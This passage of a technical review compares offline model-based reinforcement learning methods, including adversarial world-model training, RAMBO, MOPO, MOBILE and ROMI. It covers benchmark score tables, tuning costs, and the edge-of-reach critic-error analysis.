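The adversary controls the perturbations δ_z and δ_a. Each component must stay within a limit that the algorithm sets in proportion to how much states and actions vary along a trajectory. The listed values are 0.05 for image features and 0.02 for actions on most tasks, and 0.20 and 0.08 on two navigation tasks. To save time, the adversary starts from a random perturbation and takes a single gradient step to increase the error. Two or three steps gave no consistent improvement.

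The online alternative uses the simulator instead of an adversary. It plans with the current model, executes the plan in the simulator, and trains the model on what happened, so it requires access to the environment.

In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. PointMaze and Wall are navigation tasks, and Reacher again involves a two-jointed arm. The table gives percentage success rates over 50 trials, with replanning after each executed action. The results in the first three columns were obtained using gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, and those in the last column using the cross-entropy method.

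| Task | Unmodified model | Online alternative | Adversarial training | Unmodified model, cross-entropy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

With adversarial training, gradient descent roughly matched or beat the much slower search on all four tasks. Two of the tasks use a simulated robot arm and are measured by a similarity score out of 100. Gradient descent's score for arranging a rope rose from 17.7 to 39.5, the same as the search's, and its score for gathering small particles rose from 74.1 to 78.7, slightly below the search's 80.3.

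The online alternative helped only on PointMaze, and only when the planner replanned. Without replanning, its success rate there was 14 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the unmodified model and 70 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The ranking depends on the optimiser, however. With plain gradient descent and replanning, the online alternative beat adversarial training by 54 to 50 per cent on PointMaze and by 38 to 14 per cent on Wall.

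The amount of training also differed. On PushT, adversarial training used all of the roughly 20,000 recorded trajectories, while the online alternative used 6,000 new ones. On Wall, both used 1,920 trajectories, but adversarial training made two passes over them.

In a further test on Wall, Parthasarathy and colleagues varied the scale of the perturbations and found that success was stable between 0 and 0.2. At 0 there is no perturbation, so the method is just further training on the original data. If that setting did as well as the others, the adversary contributed little on this task. The evidence on the other tasks doesn't raise this problem, but it would be stronger with the same comparison.

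### Maximising error and minimising value

Training against an adversary that maximises a world model's error makes the model more robust to that adversary. In RAMBO, the model is the adversary and is trained against the policy, so the two kinds of training change the model's predictions in different ways.

Suppose a recorded push of strength 1.00 moved a block 10 centimetres. The network predicts this correctly but has a steep bump nearby, where it predicts 14 centimetres for a push of 1.02. If the goal is 14 centimetres away, gradient descent on the actions leads to 1.02, but the real block moves only about 10.2 centimetres. The error-maximising adversary finds the same bump, because the prediction there is far from the recorded outcome. Training then pulls the prediction back towards 10 centimetres, which is slightly wrong for a push of 1.02 but much closer to the truth than 14.

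A model with one input and a constant slope w shows what the objective rewards. If its error at the recorded input is e and the adversary can move the input by up to ε, the largest squared error is

( |e| + ε|w| )².

Training thus reduces the model's sensitivity to small changes as well as its error on the data. Parthasarathy and colleagues credit much of the improvement to this smoothing, and their plots show fewer spurious local minima where the planner can get stuck. They also measured prediction errors in the simulator and found that, on PushT, the unmodified model was less accurate on the planner's trajectories than on the recorded ones. Adversarial training and the online alternative both removed this disadvantage.

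A value-minimising adversary would shift the prediction for the recorded push below 10 centimetres if a shorter movement were worth less to the policy. The need to fit the data limits the size of this shift, but the resulting model is still deliberately biased. A policy that does well in this model has a margin for error, but it may reject good actions.

The error-maximising adversary provides no such margin. It also helps little with actions far from the data, because it has no recorded outcome to use as a target. If the robot has never lurched, this training can't correct a prediction that lurches are safe, whereas a value-minimising adversary can make them look dangerous. Neither objective alone guarantees that the model's value is a lower bound on the real value. Error-maximising training has an advantage when the goal isn't known in advance, because its objective needs no policy or reward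 and so the same model can serve many goals.

### Images and latent states

Of these methods, only Parthasarathy and colleagues' was tested on images. Besides the simulated tasks, they trained a model on first-person video with recorded body movements, where each action has 48 dimensions. When they applied adversarial training to another latent world model, LeWorldModel, its success rate rose from 72 to 82 per cent on PushT and from 74 to 80 per cent on Wall.

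The experiments with PMDB, MORAL, AD-RRL and the decision-time method used simulated robots whose states are physical quantities such as joint angles and velocities. A value-minimising adversary could be harder to apply to latent states, because a small distance in latent space has no fixed physical meaning. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that large perturbations of the image features can greatly reduce success, and suspect that these perturbations change what the latent state represents. An adversary that searches for low values could likewise reach latent states that correspond to no possible image, and the policy would then learn to handle situations that can't occur.

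## Adversarial models and reward penalties on the same tests

In 2022, Rigter and colleagues reported a total score for RAMBO on the D4RL robots that was twice MOPO's. Two later papers show the two methods almost level. One is *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which also includes an experiment on why these methods fail. The other is the ROMI paper, *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*. The table adds up each paper's normalised scores for the same 12 datasets.

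| Method | Approach | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | reward penalty | 413.4 | 844.0 | 769.6 |
| MOBILE | penalty on the critic's target | – | 959.5 | 857.7 |
| Count-MORL | reward penalty | – | – | 927.5 |
| RAMBO | adversarial model | 826.2 | 812.4 | 804.1 |
| ROMI | adversarial model | – | – | 953.5 |

### Why a twofold lead disappeared

RAMBO's total hardly changes between the papers, while MOPO's roughly doubles after 2022. RAMBO's total is about 4 per cent lower than MOPO's in the 2024 table and 4.5 per cent higher in the 2026 table.

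Different dataset versions don't explain the change. MOPO's original paper used an older version of the D4RL data, but Rigter and colleagues took MOPO's scores from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-Based Imagination*, which reran MOPO on version 2. Qiao and colleagues also used version 2.

The difference must therefore come from the code, the settings or both. Qiao and colleagues reran MOPO with the OfflineRL-Kit code. Over four HalfCheetah datasets, the rerun scored a total of 245.1, against 245.8 in the 2022 table. On three other datasets, where MOPO had failed completely in 2022, its score rose from −0.2 to 82.1 on Walker2d medium, from −0.3 to 93.8 on Walker2d medium-expert and from 3.3 to 84.5 on Hopper medium-expert. These three datasets account for 258 of the 356 points that MOPO gained.

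Poor settings are a plausible cause of the early failures, since Lu and colleagues found that the best penalty weight for MOPO's uncertainty estimate differed greatly between datasets. But the code also changed, and the tables don't show which of the two was responsible. Either way, most of RAMBO's original lead came from a weak baseline.

RAMBO's stable total is only partly reassuring, because the 2024 figure isn't a new measurement. It matches the total that Rigter and colleagues published for RAMBO without its initial imitation of the data. The 2026 figure comes from a rerun with half the original training time and is within 3 per cent of the original total.

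The limit on training time matters more for MOBILE. Qiao and colleagues trained every method for 1 million steps, whereas MOBILE's own paper used 3 million. MOBILE scored 102 points less in their table than in the 2024 one, with the largest gap on Hopper. Training all methods for the same number of steps is a fair way to compare how fast they learn, but it understates what a slower method eventually achieves. MOBILE's total in the 2024 table is slightly above ROMI's 953.5, though ROMI might also improve with more training.

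ROMI's lead over Count-MORL, another penalty method, is only 26 points. Qiao and colleagues picked the best of eight settings for ROMI on each dataset, which favours lucky runs. If all eight were equally good and varied between runs as much as the published scores do, picking the best would add about 20 points to ROMI's total. The Count-MORL results came from running its authors' code with the version of its count estimate that had done best on average in its own paper. The two totals are too close to show that an adversarial model is better than a well-built penalty.

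Each of the three papers introduces its own method, so none is a neutral comparison, although Sims and colleagues had no stake in whether MOPO or RAMBO ranked higher.

### Scores on narrow data and in mazes

On NeoRL's narrower data, RAMBO keeps a large lead over MOPO. The totals below cover nine datasets, again with 1 million training steps.

| Method | Approach | NeoRL total |
|---|---|---|
| ROMI | adversarial model | 472.2 |
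| CQL | no model | 466.3 |
| IQL | no model | 461.2 |
| MOBILE | penalty on the critic's target | 456.4 |
| EDAC | no model | 434.1 |
| RAMBO | adversarial model | 382.8 |
| MOPO | reward penalty | 258.1 |

RAMBO's lead of 125 points over MOPO again comes almost entirely from Hopper and Walker2d, with only 3 points from HalfCheetah. MOPO scored 0.0 on Hopper's medium dataset. MOBILE, which uses a newer penalty than MOPO, beat RAMBO by 74 points, so the gap between the two penalty methods is larger than the gap between RAMBO and MOPO.

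ROMI leads CQL by 6 points, but the standard error of ROMI's total alone is about 4.6. So there is little evidence on these narrow datasets that learning a model helps, whether the method adds a penalty or an adversary.

In the AntMaze tasks, MOBILE's total score of 173.4 is close to ROMI's 190.9, while MOPO scored 0. MOBILE reached the goal more often than ROMI in one medium-sized maze task (64.6 per cent of attempts against 51.3), but almost never in the other, where ROMI succeeded in 30.1 per cent. Qiao and colleagues copied the MOBILE and MOPO scores from another paper because neither method came with detailed settings for these tasks.

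### Tuning and computing cost

Researchers who replace a penalty with an adversary still have to choose how pessimistic to be. Trying three settings for RAMBO on every dataset took 270 runs, which Rigter and colleagues estimated at about 150 days on one graphics processor.

This dependence on tuning also affects which methods researchers can compare. Qiao and colleagues left Count-MORL out of their NeoRL table because nobody had published settings for it on that benchmark. An operator with a new robot would also have no published settings, and couldn't test candidate settings in a simulator.

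Both adversarial and penalty methods can avoid tuning for each dataset, as PMDB's fixed settings and Lu and colleagues' automatic penalty rule showed. With settings chosen offline, RAMBO's total in the 2026 table is 785.5, only 16 points above MOPO's. This comparison may not be strictly offline, because MOPO's settings may have been chosen by looking at real scores.

Adversarial training takes longer per step because the algorithm keeps updating the model. In Chen and colleagues' timings, a RAMBO epoch took 56 per cent longer than a MOBILE epoch, and ROMI and ROMBRL were slower still. But MOBILE trains for 3 million steps and RAMBO for 2 million, so if time grows in proportion to the number of steps, a full MOBILE run takes only about 4 per cent less time.

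### Training in the true simulator

Sims and colleagues tested whether a penalty works by preventing model exploitation, which benchmark scores don't show. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator and kept the rest of the training procedure, so rollouts still began at recorded states and stopped after a few steps.

A perfect model has no errors to exploit and no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero and the three methods reduce to the same algorithm. The next table compares this algorithm's results in a perfect model with MOBILE's results in a learned model. It also includes RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. Scores are averages over six runs.

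| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty methods, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
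| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, the penalty methods' total fell from 870 to 347. Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure, which is accurate for five of the nine datasets but not for HalfCheetah. (The paper prints the same average and standard deviation for two of the HalfCheetah results, so one may be a copying error. This wouldn't affect the conclusion.)

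Sims and colleagues base their explanation on what they call edge-of-reach states, which rollouts can reach only on their final step, whatever the policy. Suppose rollouts last five steps and the walking robot can't reach a certain posture before the fifth. No rollout continues from that posture, so it appears in the simulated data only as a next state. The critic therefore uses its value as a target but never updates it.

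If the critic happens to value the posture too highly, nothing corrects it. The error also passes back along the rollout with little discounting. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 at the end of five steps can add about 95 to the value estimate at the start. The policy then learns to seek out the overrated posture. Because the states that lead there are similar to the posture, raising their values probably raises the network's estimate for the posture too, and the cycle repeats.

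A small test supports this explanation. An agent moved a point in a plane by adding each action to the point's position. It trained on the true dynamics, but with 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. Returns improved at first, but then the policy began heading for places it had never visited. Eventually it ignored the reward, and its estimated values grew without limit. Sims and colleagues solved the problem by supplying correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

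RAVL applies the same idea without knowing the correct values. It trains several critics, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target:

Q_i(s, a) moves towards r + γ × the smallest Q_j(s′, a′) over all critics j.

The critics give similar values to states they have trained on and tend to give different values to states they haven't, so taking the minimum lowers the value of edge-of-reach states most. An extra term in the loss keeps the critics diverse. EDAC uses the same critics without a model, where they penalise unfamiliar actions. In RAVL, the simulated actions come from the current policy, so the penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar states.

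In learned models, RAVL scored a total of 927 on the 12 datasets without a penalty for model uncertainty, which puts it between MOPO and MOBILE in the 2024 table. It took about 70 per cent less time than MOBILE overall, because it needed a third as many epochs on most datasets. Increasing the number of critics from 2 to 100 added only about 1 per cent to the running time. RAVL does require tuning. Sims and colleagues searched over the number of critics, the diversity weight, the rollout length and the share of real data, and retuned the diversity weight for the true simulator.

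The experiment matters less in practice than the scores suggest, because someone with a perfect simulator could run full episodes, and the edge would disappear. The danger is that engineers improve the model but keep the short rollouts and settings that suited a worse one. In a further test on Walker2d's medium-expert data, MOPO's score fell as the model became more accurate, even though Sims and colleagues tried five penalty weights.

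### Model error and critic error

The experiment separates two errors that a benchmark score combines. Let Q̂ be the critic's estimate of a policy's value, Ĵ its true value in the model and J its value in the real environment. Then

Q̂ − J = (Q̂ − Ĵ) + (Ĵ − J).

The difference Ĵ − J is the overstatement from model exploitation, and Q̂ − Ĵ is the critic's own error, which can be large even if the model is perfect.

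Sims and colleagues argue that critic error is the main problem on D4RL. Without a penalty, the critic's value estimates in a learned model rose above 10 billion on Walker2d's medium-expert data. The rewards in simulated rollouts stayed below 10 per step, so with γ = 0.99 no policy could have a discounted return above 1,000 in that model. The critic must therefore have caused nearly all of the overestimation.

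They also compared average rewards per step in the model and under the true dynamics. The figures were 4.89 and 5.01 for HalfCheetah medium, 2.37 and 2.44 for Hopper medium-replay, and 3.96 in both cases for Walker2d medium-expert. This is good evidence that the models didn't produce large false rewards. It is weaker evidence that they were safe to optimise a policy in, because a model can predict the next few rewards correctly and still predict a posture from which the robot would fall under the true dynamics.

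The argument that penalties work by accident is also only partly convincing. Sims and colleagues found that MOPO's penalty was correlated with the variance of RAVL's critics (0.49 on Hopper, 0.43 on Walker2d and 0.27 on HalfCheetah). The penalty therefore tends to fall on states where the critic is untrained, but the correlation is modest. On tasks with camera images, they got better results by keeping an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL's critics, which suggests that model errors and critic errors both matter there. They acknowledge that the D4RL models are unusually accurate and that other environments may need both remedies.

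### What the result implies for adversarial models

Sims and colleagues include RAMBO among the methods that fail as models become more accurate, but they didn't test an adversarially trained model. Their experiment doesn't establish that RAMBO fails this way, because its adversary doesn't depend on uncertainty and so would remain active in an accurate model.

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 1,000 to an edge-of-reach posture that is really worth 80. Because reaching that posture then looks far better than the alternatives, RAMBO's model gradient makes it less likely. This would steer rollouts away from the overrated posture, but it would also make a correct model wrong. It would not change the value of 1,000, and it might act too slowly to stop the cycle. RAMBO would have no such protection with the adversarial weight at zero, which was its best setting on four of the 12 robot datasets.

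The implication differs for other adversaries. PMDB's adversary chooses among trained networks, so if they were all exact, it would have no effect, just as a penalty would have none. MORAL simulates until a terminal state, so its rollouts have no cutoff edge. ARMOR's rollouts can last a full episode, and it also trains its critics to give the learned policy low values relative to the reference, so it should be less exposed to the edge problem than RAMBO.

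Rigter and colleagues chose settings offline using a sum that combines the size and the variance of the critic's average value late in training, and this sum provides some indirect evidence. For five-step rollouts, the table shows the real score followed by this sum on the Hopper datasets where the adversary helped most and on all four Walker2d datasets.

| Dataset | With adversary | Without adversary |
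|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 92.8 / 300 | 47.5 / 314 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 93.5 / 309 | 36.7 / 263 |
| Walker2d random | 0.2 / 120 million | 11.5 / 2.5 billion |
| Walker2d medium | 76.8 / 2,124 | 86.9 / 339 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 62.1 / 4.3 million | 85.0 / 259 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 31.7 / 20 million | 50.8 / 6.9 billion |

A reward of 4 per step, typical of Walker2d, makes a policy worth about 400. A sum in the millions means the critic's average value was either extremely large or fluctuating by thousands. The adversary evidently didn't prevent this on three of the Walker2d datasets, and on medium-replay the critic was stable only without the adversary. The sums could come from values that were too high, as in the edge-of-reach problem, or too low, as an overly strong adversary would make them.

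On Hopper, the critic's values stayed plausible with or without the adversary, but the adversary at least roughly doubled the real score. Runaway critic values can't explain the poor scores there, so the policy exploiting the model is a more likely cause. RAMBO's adversary may therefore help with model error but do little for an unstable critic, or even make it worse.

The table also limits how far one can generalise from the experiment with the true simulator. Without the adversary, RAMBO is close to the basic procedure that Sims and colleagues say breaks down, but the sum stayed below 1,100 on ten of the 12 datasets. The exceptions were Walker2d's random and medium-expert datasets, and Sims and colleagues also saw values explode on the medium-expert one. RAMBO draws half of each training batch from the recorded data and starts from an imitation policy, and either may keep the critic stable.

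### Comparing value in the model with value in reality

The most direct test of exploitation is to run a finished policy in both its model and the real environment and compare the returns. Such tests on MOReL and PMDB show that a cut-off and an adversary can each keep the model's estimate low. They don't show which does so more reliably, because they use different datasets and different kinds of pessimism.

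The papers that the score tables come from don't make this comparison for both approaches. Qiao and colleagues plot the critic's values for RAMBO and ROMI, not the policies' returns in the model.

A critic's value is also not directly comparable to a benchmark score, because the critic discounts later rewards, while the D4RL score counts all rewards in an episode equally. If Hopper moves well for 500 steps and then falls, it loses about half its score, but with γ = 0.99 its value at the start drops by less than 1 per cent. A critic could therefore assign the same value to this policy and to one that never falls, and be nearly correct about both.

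A fair test would use the same discounting and starting states for the model and the real environment, and would record the critic's estimate separately. It would also need to report whether the model's value for a policy is above or below the real value, because pessimistic methods are supposed to understate it. A model value of 60 for a policy really worth 80 is a downside of caution, while a model value of 80 for a policy worth 60 is a sign that the policy is exploiting the model. Averaging absolute gaps would treat these errors as equally bad.
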